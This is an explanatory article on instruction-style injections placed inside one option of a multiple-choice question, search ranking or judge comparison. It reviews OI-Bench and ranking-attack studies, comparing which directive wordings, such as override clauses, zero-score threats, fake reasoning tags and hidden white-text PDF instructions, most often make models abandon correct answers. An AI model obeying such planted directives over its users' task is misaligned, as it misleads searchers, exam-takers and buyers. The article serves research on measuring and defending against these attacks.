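# How instructions inside one option change a language model's choice among several

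## What is an instruction-style injection in a choice among options?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often pick one item from several. Companies and researchers use them to answer multiple-choice tests, order search results, select a software tool for a job, recommend products and decide which of two essays is better. Usually someone other than the user wrote the items. An instruction-style injection is a command inside an item to choose that item, rather than a reason to choose it. Security researchers treat it as a form of prompt injection, the practice of slipping commands into a model's input.

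Here is a simple test question as an examiner would set it:

> Which planet is closest to the Sun?
> (A) Venus
> (B) Mercury
> (C) Mars
> (D) Earth

And here it is with a fifth option:

> Which planet is closest to the Sun?
> (A) Venus
> (B) Mercury
> (C) Mars
> (D) Earth
> (E) [a sentence telling the model to pick option E]

Option E has nothing to do with planets, and a pupil would probably take it for a printing error, but models sometimes pick it. *OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, built from such pairs. The paper shows an arithmetic example in which the model works out the right answer, A, and then switches to E because E contains a threat that any other choice will score zero.

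Each item the model can choose is a *candidate*, or *option*. A *directive* is an instruction inside a candidate about what to choose, rather than a description of the candidate. *Option injection* means either adding a candidate that contains only a directive, like option E, or placing a directive inside a candidate that already has other content, such as a product description. The difference matters when researchers count results, because an added option E is always a wrong answer, whereas a product whose description contains a directive may still be the best product on the page.

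### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text, and replies by continuing that sequence. Liou and colleagues used one template for all their questions. It states the task, gives the question, lists the choices and then specifies the answer format. The directive appears among the choices, so genuine instructions come before and after it, in the same plain English.

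Putting the options in separate messages may not distinguish them from the request. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) uses a search-ranking prompt that sends each passage as its own user message, then asks for the ranking in a final user message. Text from a stranger's web page therefore reaches the model with the same "user" label as the request.

The model has to work out from the wording which sentences are instructions and which are material to be judged. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In *boundary confusion*, the model fails to separate a document's content from instructions planted in it. In *priority confusion*, it fails to keep to the original criteria when it meets a conflicting instruction. Both terms describe patterns of behaviour. The experiments counted changed decisions and did not look inside the models,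 so any particular failure could be either or both.

### What the attacker has to control

In computer security, a threat model is a description of what an attacker knows and can do. Qian and colleagues use a modest one. The attacker is a content provider that wants more visitors and can edit one of the passages a *ranker* will compare. A ranker is a language model that orders search results by relevance. The provider has no access to the model's weights, which many earlier attacks on neural search systems required, and doesn't make a long series of trial queries. It appends text P\* to its own passage d\*, which gives the attacked passage d̂\* = [d\*; P\*]. The attack succeeds completely if the ranker prefers d̂\* to every other passage in the pool. The provider doesn't need to see or change the others.

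An attacker cannot know where their passage will appear among the options. A researcher who adds option E can refer to it by letter, but a web page might enter the comparison as number 2 or number 17. Qian and colleagues therefore put a distinctive marker in the passage and refer to that marker in the directive. They built two attacks this way. *Decision Objective Hijacking* replaces the ranking task with the task of finding the marker. It is a "grey-box" attack because it assumes that the attacker has partial knowledge of the system, namely the required form of reply, such as the letter A or B. *Decision Criteria Hijacking* keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance so that the marked passage counts as the most relevant. It is a "black-box" attack because it requires no knowledge of the system.

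In many real settings, the attacker is allowed to write the candidate. Sellers write their own listings, and job applicants write their own CVs. Adding a whole new candidate requires slightly more access, because the attacker must be able to put an extra entry on the list. A tampered exam question is therefore better understood as a measurement tool than as a likely attack. An *adaptive attack* involves a stronger attacker, who uses knowledge of the defence to design text that defeats it, or to search for such text by machine. A defence that stops a fixed list of test sentences may well fail against such an attacker.

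### Commands, claims and optimised strings

An *override clause* is the part of a directive that tells the model to disregard the question or the other options. A directive doesn't need one. The simplest of the 16 types of injected text in *OI-Bench* just asks the model to choose E. Two other types also tell the model to ignore the question, one with a reward attached and one with a penalty.

Text other than directives can also make a model favour a candidate. A false or flattering claim about the candidate, such as an invented award on a product page, gives the model bad evidence, but a model that believes the claim is still comparing the options. The distinction between directives and claims is not always clear. One of the 16 injection types in *OI-Bench* states that experts have deliberated and found E to be correct, and it contains no command. An average over all 16 types therefore combines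 cases where the model obeys a command with cases where it believes a claim.

A search procedure produces machine-optimised text by repeatedly changing words or characters and keeping the changes that raise the candidate's position. The result may be unreadable. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Kumar and Lakkaraju in which nonsensical strings reliably raised a product's rank. Later methods produce more natural prose but often need many rounds of refinement or access to the model's internals, whereas writing a directive takes no technical skill.

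A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, fact-checking won't stop a bare command, and a filter for commands won't catch a false claim that an option won an award.

### Four formats for comparing candidates

Which options a directive can affect depends on what the model reads at one time. Suppose a search for "how to descale a kettle" returns four passages, A to D, and a model has to rank them. Developers can set up the ranking in four ways.

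| Format | What the model reads in one call | What it returns | Calls needed to order four passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The query and one passage | A relevance score, or a yes or no | 4 |
| Pairwise | The query and two passages | The better of the two | 6, or 12 with each pair in both orders |
| Setwise | The query and a small set, here all four | The best of the set | 3 (pick the best, remove it, repeat) |
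| Listwise | The query and the whole list | A complete order, such as B, D, A, C | 1 |

Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, proposed the pairwise format because they thought off-the-shelf models did not fully understand the pointwise and listwise tasks. With it, a model with 20 billion parameters performed about as well as the best earlier method, which used the much larger GPT-4. Comparing every pair takes many comparisons, because a list of n passages contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 passages. Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, proposed the setwise format as a more efficient alternative. Usage of the term "setwise" varies somewhat. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*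 (2025), the setwise model returns a subset of relevant passages instead of a single winner.

If passage C contains a directive, the pointwise model's input includes only C. The directive can include a request for a high score, but it cannot direct the model to pass over the other passages because they are not in the input. Yin and colleagues did not test the pointwise format because the attacks they were studying target preferences between documents. In the pairwise format, the directive appears in each of C's three comparisons and has to work each time. In the setwise and listwise formats, it appears alongside all the rival passages at once. An ordinary multiple-choice question is, in effect, a setwise task with a fixed set.

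The same terms apply to an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores answers or picks the best of several, but "listwise" can have a different meaning there. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) calls a judgment pointwise, pairwise or listwise according to whether the model sees one sample, two, or more than two. It classifies the output separately, as a score, a ranking or a selection. A judge that picks the best of five essays is therefore "listwise" in this scheme but "setwise" in search research.

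### From "ignore previous instructions" to rigged choices

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an order to ignore the task and print something else. This happened even after he added a warning that the text might contain such orders. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by joining fixed code to whatever a visitor types into a form, a malicious visitor can type code that becomes part of the command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but in April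 2023 he added that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

Defenders have since tried other methods. *Sanitisation* removes, rewrites or neutralises suspicious text in a candidate before the deciding model reads it. A *structured comparison* fixes what the model compares and how, so that one candidate's free text cannot set the rules for all. Developers can also train a model to respect an *instruction hierarchy*, in which their own and the user's instructions outrank text found in data.

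In the first attacks, the attacker was the user. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) studied two such attacks on GPT-3, using simple handwritten inputs. Goal hijacking diverts the model to another task, and prompt leaking gets it to reveal its instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) considered attackers other than the user. In *indirect prompt injection*, the instructions reach the model through material it has to process, rather than from its user or developer. An attacker can plant them on a web page and promote the page with the usual search-engine techniques, or email them to someone whose mail program uses a model. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions invisible to human visitors still took effect in Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the browser.

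A directive inside a candidate is usually an indirect prompt injection whose author wants only to win a comparison. Greshake and colleagues worried about broader harms, such as stolen data, fraud and self-spreading malware. Tests of the narrower case came later. Al Masoud and colleagues list a 2024 attack by Shi and colleagues that makes an LLM judge select the response the attacker chose. Qian and colleagues followed with ranking attacks in 2025. *OI-Bench* appeared in 2026, the same year that Yin and colleagues replicated the ranking attacks and extended them to more models and subject areas.

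### Measuring the damage

These studies report percentages that look alike but mean different things. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first in their normal form and then with an injected option E. It gets 80 right the first time. The second run comes out as follows.

| | Right | Chose E | Chose another wrong option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it first got right | 60 | 14 | 6 | 80 |
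| Questions it first got wrong | 5 | 4 | 11 | 20 |
| All questions | 65 | 18 | 17 | 100 |

Accuracy with the injection is 65%. The *accuracy drop*, which is accuracy without the injection minus accuracy with it, is 15 percentage points. The *adoption rate*, the share of all cases in which the model picks the injected candidate, is 18%.

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of cases in which the injection changes the decision, but studies define such a change differently, so the same answers can yield different rates. *OI-Bench* counts an attack as successful whenever a correct answer turns wrong, whether or not the model chose E. That happened to 20 answers, which is 25% of the 80 that were right at first, or 20% of all 100. The wording in *OI-Bench*, "the percentage of such samples", could mean either. Qian and Yin and their colleagues count an attack as successful only if the injected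 candidate itself ranks first, which would make the ASR 18%.

A reader also can't convert one measure into another without the full table. The accuracy drop is a net figure, 20 correct answers lost minus 5 gained. It could be zero even if dozens of answers changed, as long as the same number became right as became wrong. Adoption leaves out the 6 questions on which the model switched from the right answer to a wrong option other than E, and it includes 4 that the model had already got wrong.

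The gaps are just as wide in real data. When option E carried threats, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in *OI-Bench* rose from 79.8% to 85.8%, yet its ASR was 5.0% and it picked E in only 1.4% of cases. On the reported averages, more than twice as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Liou, Tang and Yen (2026), in *Obedience or Vigilance?*, a short forerunner of *OI-Bench*, found a similar split in the model QwQ-32B. With a plain request to choose E, adoption stayed below 10% and accuracy rose from 50% to about 55%. With a self-contradictory directive, adoption reached about 50% and accuracy fell to about 27%. The small gain may not be due to the request, because the researchers had chosen 600 questions that the model answered correctly and 600 that it did not. If the model normally scores above 50%, ordinary variation between runs could raise the figure.

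Studies also differ in how they count unusable replies. *OI-Bench* marks a reply in the wrong format as incorrect, so a model that merely garbles its last line can add to the ASR. The ranking studies leave such replies out of the count, which can shrink the sample a great deal. In one listwise test by Qian and colleagues, the success rate of 94.9% for Google's Gemma-3-27B is based on 256 cases, compared with 4,095 for the smaller Gemma-3-12B.

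In search, an injection can change the model's decision without making the results worse. A passage with a directive may beat another passage that is just as irrelevant, which counts as a successful attack but doesn't harm the person searching. Yin and colleagues therefore also measured nDCG@10, a standard score for how well the top ten results put the most relevant documents first. In some subject areas, they found a high ASR without a severe loss of ranking quality.

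## How much accuracy do models lose on multiple-choice questions?

The 12 models in *OI-Bench* averaged 80.4% accuracy on ordinary four-option questions and 69.6% when an added option E contained a threat. Few models had results close to the average. Under the harshest directive, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.7% to 1.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored about five points higher than they had without an injection.

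### How the benchmark works

Liou and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three public tests. MMLU covers factual knowledge in 57 subjects, LogiQA contains logic problems from civil service exams, and HellaSwag consists of short passages that need a sensible ending. The researchers used ready-made subsets designed to rank models in nearly the same order as the full tests. In pilot runs, scores on the HellaSwag and MMLU subsets were within about one point of scores on the full tests. On LogiQA the gap was 4.5 points, even after they removed one model that had failed to return many answers.

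Each model answered every question once with options A to D and then once with each of 16 versions of option E, which makes 48,000 injected questions per model. The 16 versions fall into four families:

- Social compliance (five versions) appeals to officials, regulations, experts or reference works.
- Bonus framing (three) promises money or extra marks.
- Threat framing (four) warns of a zero score, a computer virus or a bomb.
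- Instructional interference (four) covers flattery, a self-contradictory statement, an imitation of finished reasoning and a plain request.

The question and the first four options stayed the same throughout.

### Results by model

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with models ordered by their standard score. The last column shows accuracy under one directive from the threat family, which combines an override clause with the threat of a zero score.

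| Model | Standard | Social compliance | Bonus | Threat | Interference | Harshest directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 88.2 | 74.3 | 88.4 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 82.5 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 77.9 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.3 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.9 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 28.8 |
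| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.1 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 79.1 | 47.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 83.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 78.1 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 71.9 | 73.8 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 69.6 | 68.9 | 58.3 | 48.4 | 64.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.3 | 65.4 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 57.8 |
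| Mean | 80.4 | 78.5 | 75.7 | 69.6 | 74.9 | 48.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.5%, so far below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options that it must have chosen E or given an unusable reply almost every time. GPT-5 lost only about one point in three of the four families, but it lost 15 points under threats. A single wording can lower accuracy much more than the average for its family.

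Accuracy losses also varied with the type of question. Liou and colleagues report separate results on the three tests for three models, and each model's accuracy fell least, or not at all, on LogiQA. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 19.0 points on HellaSwag, 9.6 on MMLU and 4.4 on LogiQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 13.5 points on HellaSwag and 19.0 on MMLU but gained about one on LogiQA. Qwen3-8B lost almost six points on both HellaSwag and MMLU and nothing on LogiQA. The attack success rate (ASR) was also lowest on LogiQA for all three models. Perhaps logic problems make a model process the options more closely than sentence-completion tasks do, but the researchers did not test this.

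The injected option always came last in these tests, as option E. Liou and colleagues suspected that models might treat a fifth option as an anomaly, since these questions normally have four, so they swapped the injected option with one of the first four and reran three models. The ASR rose from 27.8% to 38.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 19.1% to 31.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 15.6% to 40.6% for Qwen3-8B. The main results may therefore understate the effect of a directive in the middle of a list. However, the researchers do not say whether they also changed the letter named in the directive. If they did not, a directive in place B would have recommended E, which now held one of the original options, and the extra errors would be harder to interpret.

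### Are more capable models safer?

Liou and colleagues conclude that more capable models are not necessarily more robust, and their figures broadly support this. Across the 12 models, standard accuracy has a correlation of about −0.1 with average ASR and about 0.4 with the average accuracy drop. The second correlation would mean that better models lose slightly more accuracy, but with only 12 models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

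Four developers had a weaker and a stronger model of the same generation in the test, which allows a closer comparison. These are averages over all 16 directives:

| Weaker and stronger model | Accuracy drop (points) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 | 1.6 and 4.5 | 8.4% and 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Pro | 9.0 and 16.1 | 28.3% and 20.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 2.0 and 5.4 | 7.2% and 9.2% |
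| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B | 4.3 and 6.2 | 15.8% and 14.2% |

The stronger model lost more accuracy in every pair, yet in three of the four it abandoned a smaller share of its correct answers (a lower ASR). This can happen because the accuracy drop is a net figure. A weaker model starts with more wrong answers, and some of them become right when anything about the question changes, which offsets its losses. A reader would therefore conclude from accuracy alone that scale makes models more vulnerable, but from ASR alone that it helps a little.

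A model's developer predicts its average ASR better than its score does. The Gemini and DeepSeek models had average ASRs between 19% and 28%, the two Qwen models were near 15%, and every model from OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Anthropic was below 10%. This suggests that something in how each company trains its models affects ASR, although the study was not designed to show what.

### Problems with the published figures

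Some of the accuracy drops that Liou and colleagues report do not match the accuracies they report. For DeepSeek-R1, all four drops are 0.86 points too large, as if they had subtracted from a standard score of 87.8% instead of the 86.9% in their table. They report a 16.1-point drop for GPT-5 under threats, but subtracting the accuracies gives 15.1. These discrepancies barely affect the averages. The reported mean drop under threats is 10.9 points, while subtraction gives 10.8.

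The ASR's unclear denominator matters more. It could be all questions or only those the model originally answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's results under threats suggest that Liou and colleagues used the second. The model's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 48.4%, with an ASR of 42.7%. If the ASR were a share of all questions, then out of every 100 the model would have lost about 43 of its 70 correct answers and corrected about 21 of the 30 it had missed, which is hard to believe of a model under attack. If the ASR is a share of the 70 correct answers, the model lost about 30 of them and corrected eight or nine others, which is far more plausible.

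The table by directive seems to give ASRs as shares of all questions, while the table by model seems to give them as shares of originally correct answers. When averaged by family, the ASRs in the table by directive are about 0.80 times those in the table by model. The mean standard accuracy is also 0.80, as one would expect if the denominators differ in this way. If so, ASRs from the two tables can't be compared without converting them first.

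The researchers' prompt asked for a direct answer without reasoning or explanation, but they report running the models in reasoning mode, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The sample replies contain long stretches of reasoning. Some models may have answered at once while others reasoned first, so the results cannot show whether reasoning protects a model from the directive or gives the directive more chances to take effect.

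### What would a harmless fifth option do?

*OI-Bench* has no neutral control with an irrelevant option E that contains no directive. Adding E changes the number of options, the length of the question and the permitted answers, and any of these could affect accuracy even without a directive. The accuracy drop therefore combines any such effects with the effect of the directive.

Other studies give a rough idea of the missing figure. *A Study on the Vulnerability of Test Questions against ChatGPT-based Cheating* (2024) found that adding a fifth option lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by about 2%. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) found that the accuracy of most newer models declined only slightly as the number of false options rose from one to nine on a harder version of MMLU. Both studies added options that were relevant to the question. *Resurrecting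 saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025) came closest to testing neutral options, because it added names of cities to biology questions, which would not have tempted anyone who knew some biology. Even so, going from four options to ten lowered the models' accuracy by 9–13% of its original level.

A newer model also lost accuracy when it had more options. Bayram (2026), in *Turkish MMLU Pro*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 981 Turkish exam questions, first with their original five options and then with five more from other questions in the same subject. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.1%, although no option contained a directive. The model got 115 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and it chose a borrowed option on 102 of them. Some of those borrowed options may also have been correct answers. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on negatively worded questions,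 such as "which of these is not...", and by 5.9 points on the rest. Bayram also shuffled the ten options, so their order changed as well as their number.

Adding one harmless option would presumably lower accuracy less than adding five or six. The mildest directives in *OI-Bench* also suggest a small effect, since mean accuracy rose by one to two points when E offered a large sum of money, offered extra marks or warned of a virus. An extra option by itself therefore probably lowers accuracy only slightly, perhaps by a point or two. That is enough to account for the whole mean loss of 1.9 points under social compliance, so the benchmark doesn't show that appeals to authority lower accuracy on average. It is far smaller than the loss of about 31 points on the harshest directive.

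### Why some scores rose

A neutral option would also help explain the strangest result in the benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with each of the 16 directives than with none, scoring between 82.7% and 87.7%. Gains that large and consistent over 3,000 questions are not due to chance. If the ASR is a share of originally correct answers, then under threats the model lost about 4 of every 80 correct answers and corrected 10 of the 20 it had missed. An irrelevant threat contains no information about physics or history, so the model cannot have got those 10 answers from it.

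A mundane explanation is that many of those 20 were correct answers in the wrong format. *OI-Bench* counts badly formatted replies as errors, and it required a last line with a set phrase, the letter and the text of the chosen option. If Haiku often broke the format with four options but seldom with five, its score would rise without any change in what it knew. The researchers acknowledge that their software can fail to extract an answer, but they don't report how often it did. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (2024) recommends separating format errors from wrong answers, because a score that counts only well-formatted replies can miss correct ones.

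Scoring rules can move results by this much. When Bayram scored 22 models by both a strict rule and an older, looser one, the looser rule gave results 2 to 13 points higher. It was too generous because it could mark a wrong letter as correct.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They added a sentence to multiple-choice questions stating that another source had picked a particular option, and they counted unusable replies separately. Across four models, 4.9% of replies to the plain questions were unusable. The rate fell to 2.7% when the sentence attributed a wrong option to most people and to 2.0% when it attributed one to an expert. With an irrelevant sentence of similar length, it was 5.4%. Naming a letter seems to make a model more likely to reply with a letter. Nearly all the unusable replies to questions with a misleading sentence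 came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 11.0%, while no other model exceeded 0.2%. This shows the same mechanism in a related model, at roughly the scale needed to explain Haiku 4.5's gain. It doesn't prove the format explanation, because Haiku is a different model and Liou and colleagues put their text inside an option.

Liou and colleagues suggest instead that an injection may sometimes elicit more careful reasoning. That fits Grok 4.1 better than Haiku. Grok gained most, almost six points each time, from the two directives with an override clause, which also sharply lowered Gemini's scores. Its score fell by three to four points with a plain request and with the self-contradictory directive. Haiku's score rose with every injection, which looks more like a fault in the baseline than a reaction to manipulation. The two explanations could each be right for different models.

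If formatting lowered the standard scores, the benchmark underestimates how much accuracy models lose. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 69.6% on the standard questions but about 78% with three of the milder directives. Measured from 78%, its loss on the harshest directive would be 73 points instead of 64.

### The pilot study and regression to the mean

Liou and colleagues first suggested that odd options make a model more careful after the pilot study with QwQ-32B. The model's accuracy rose by about five points when option E contained a plain request or an odd piece of flattery. They attributed the rise to a "caution effect" in which the extra option leads the model to recheck A to D.

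Their choice of questions, half of which the model had already answered correctly and half of which it had not, could produce that gain without any caution. Language models answer some questions the same way every time and others almost at random. Suppose that a model always gets 75% of a question bank right, always gets 15% wrong, and has even odds on the remaining 10%. It will score about 80% on a first run. Now pick 600 questions it got right and 600 it got wrong, and ask them all again:

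| Result on first run | Questions | Questions with even odds | Right on second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 38 | 581 |
| Wrong | 600 | 150 | 75 |
| Total | 1,200 | 188 | 656 (54.7%) |

On a second attempt, accuracy rises from 50% to almost 55%, even though the model has not improved. Wrong answers were scarce to begin with, and a quarter of them were wrong by chance, so the wrong half of the sample contains many chance results, while the right half contains few. More answers therefore change from wrong to right than from right to wrong, an effect called regression to the mean.

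The percentages in this example are invented, and QwQ-32B may have fewer unsettled answers. Liou and colleagues used a low temperature, which limits random variation, and the same random seed for both conditions. The low temperature does not remove the problem, because any added text can still change an unsettled answer. Asking the same 1,200 questions again with a neutral fifth option would show how much of the gain is real. Regression to the mean does not explain the pilot's steep fall with a self-contradictory directive, because the fall was in the opposite direction. It also does not explain Haiku's gain, because nobody chose the *OI-Bench* questions by whether Haiku had answered them correctly.

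### Instructions hidden in an exam paper

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, tried an even simpler attack on easier questions. They made PDF files containing one or two sums, such as 1 + 2, as multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. At the top of each file, they put an instruction to skip the question and give a particular answer. The instruction was in black text in some files and white text on a white page in others. A human marker would not see the white text, but a program that reads the file's text still could.

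The researchers used sums that every model can do, so that wrong answers would reflect obedience to the instruction rather than difficulty. They tested the single multiple-choice sum five times, and the instruction named a different wrong answer each time, including two letters that were not among the choices. With black text, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 followed the instruction all five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 followed it three times. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, although on a true-or-false question Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instruction both times it named a wrong answer. White text misled GPT-4o as often as black text did, had some effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and left the others mostly correct.

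This is an indirect prompt injection but not an option injection, because the instruction comes before the question and applies to the whole file. A dishonest seller or job applicant usually controls only one entry among several. The results are single replies rather than accuracy rates, and single replies can be erratic. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked "1 + 2 = 3" as false with no injection in the file. The study is good evidence that a model that can answer a question correctly may still give a different answer when instructed to, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

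Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored the instruction in the multiple-choice PDF but nearly always failed on the harshest directive in *OI-Bench*. The tests differed in the wording and position of the instruction and in the difficulty of the questions, so a good result in one test does not reliably predict a good result in another.

### Models released in 2026

All 12 models tested in *OI-Bench* date from 2025. No one appears to have published a rerun on models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether Gemini's successors still fail almost completely or Haiku's successors still resist the instructions.

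Two studies from September 2026 tested something similar, but used claims about the answer instead of instructions. Ravikiran and Vohra added a sentence after the options that named a wrong option as the answer, and counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to it. When the sentence credited that option to a subject expert, Gemma 4 31B switched 66.0% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B each 37.0%, and GPT-5.4 17.0%. But four-fifths of the questions were in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, and the models were often uncertain of the answers. On the English questions, the rate averaged over four kinds of credited source ranged from 3.8% for Claude to 14.6% for Qwen. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where they could.

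Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested three models with reasoning turned on. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, asserting without support that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 then chose that option 49% of the time, compared with 21% when the sentence gave invented medical evidence for it. The unsupported assertion also misled the other two models more often than the invented evidence did.

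Believing an expert is a different failure from obeying a command, and it is often sensible. GPT-5.4's answers depended on who was speaking. An assertion raised its choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, 53 when it was unattributed, and only 4 when it came from a patient. A directive inside an option comes from a source with an obvious interest in the result, but neither study tested whether the newer models would discount it in the same way.

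## Which wording does the damage, and why do models obey it?

Most directives in *OI-Bench* do little harm. Eleven of the 16 had an average ASR below 10%, including the plain request to choose E, the promise of a fortune and the bomb threat. The other five were a threat of a zero score, two directives with an override clause, a self-contradictory statement and an imitation of finished reasoning.

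### What the override clause adds

Two of the directives offer extra marks for choosing E, and two threaten a zero score for choosing anything else. In each pair, only one directive includes an override clause. The table compares all four with the plain request, using averages over all 12 models and all three tests. The ASRs appear to be shares of all questions, and a negative drop means accuracy rose.

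| Directive | Describes the question as special | Commands the model to pick E | Has an override clause | ASR | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | No | Yes | No | 6.4% | 1.1 |
| Extra marks | No | No | No | 4.6% | −1.1 |
| Extra marks with override | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21.7% | 17.2 |
| Zero score | Yes | No | No | 17.9% | 13.2 |
| Zero score with override | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34.6% | 31.0 |

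In both pairs, the version with the override clause has an ASR about 17 points higher and an accuracy drop about 18 points larger. The penalty pair isolates the clause better, because both of its directives describe the question as special and differ only in the clause and the direct command that goes with it. The bonus directives also differ in whether they describe the question as special. The only three directives in the benchmark with that description are also the three most damaging, so the description may cause some of the harm that appears to come from the clause.

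The command probably adds little by itself. The plain request has an ASR of 6.4%, and the least effective directive, a promise of 100 million dollars, has an ASR of 4.2%, which may be due only to the disturbance of adding a fifth option. But a command could have more effect next to a threat than it has alone. To separate these effects, researchers would need directives that *OI-Bench* lacks, above all an override clause with no reward or penalty. They would also need several wordings of each type, because the benchmark has only one.

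The average also hides opposite results. Adding the clause and the command to the penalty lowered accuracy by about 42 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and by smaller amounts for seven other models. GPT-5 instead scored lower under the plain penalty (56.9%) than under the version with the clause (62.5%). Its accuracy stayed above 86% with both bonus directives, so the penalty itself seems to have affected it. The clause lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy even without a penalty, from 86.5% to 24.0% when E offered extra marks.

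One possible explanation for GPT-5's result is that its developer trained it to recognise orders to disregard the question, because they are the best-known form of prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that current models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, not by keeping track of where text came from. A model with that kind of defence could resist the cruder directive and obey the subtler one. *OI-Bench* does not test this explanation.

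### A zero score outweighs a bomb

The threat of a zero score has an ASR of 17.9%, far higher than the directive that threatens to kill people unless the model picks E (7.0%) or the one about a computer virus (4.5%). This suggests that models do not weigh up the consequences described in option E, since the largest stakes should then have the largest effect.

Models also respond weakly to penalties that a user actually sets. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science and told them that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and "I don't know" would score zero. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is 99% for a penalty of 100. The models typically declined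 to answer less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong, and raising the penalty from 1 to 100 hardly changed this.

These results make it unlikely that models follow the zero-score directive by simply weighing gains against losses. But the two tasks differ, because Mohamadi and colleagues' models had to judge how likely they were to be wrong before they could act on the penalty, whereas the directive specifies which answer avoids it. Unlike a bomb, a zero score is also plausible in an exam. It makes every other answer worthless, so a model that takes the rule as genuine has no trade-off to consider.

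### Authority, imitation reasoning and self-contradiction

The five appeals to authority in *OI-Bench* had low ASRs, between 6.3% and 9.4%. The claim that experts had found E to be correct had the highest ASR and produced the largest accuracy drop of the five, 4.3 points.

Other studies have found that authority has a much stronger effect. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites work by Kumar and Chopra in which a note labelled as a verified source supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of the eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers. This may be because a wrong trivia answer could be true as far as the model knows, whereas option E in *OI-Bench* contains only a sentence about option E, which cannot answer a question that asks for a planet, even if an expert endorses it.

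The imitation of finished reasoning had an ASR of 13.9%, but nearly all the damage was in four models. Accuracy fell by 38.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 30.2 for DeepSeek-R1, 25.8 for Qwen3-235B and 8.9 for Qwen3-8B. The other eight models lost less than half a point on average. DeepSeek's and Qwen's models mark off their own reasoning with tags like those in the directive, so they may process the line as the end of that reasoning. Liou and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the format matches patterns the models learned to generate.

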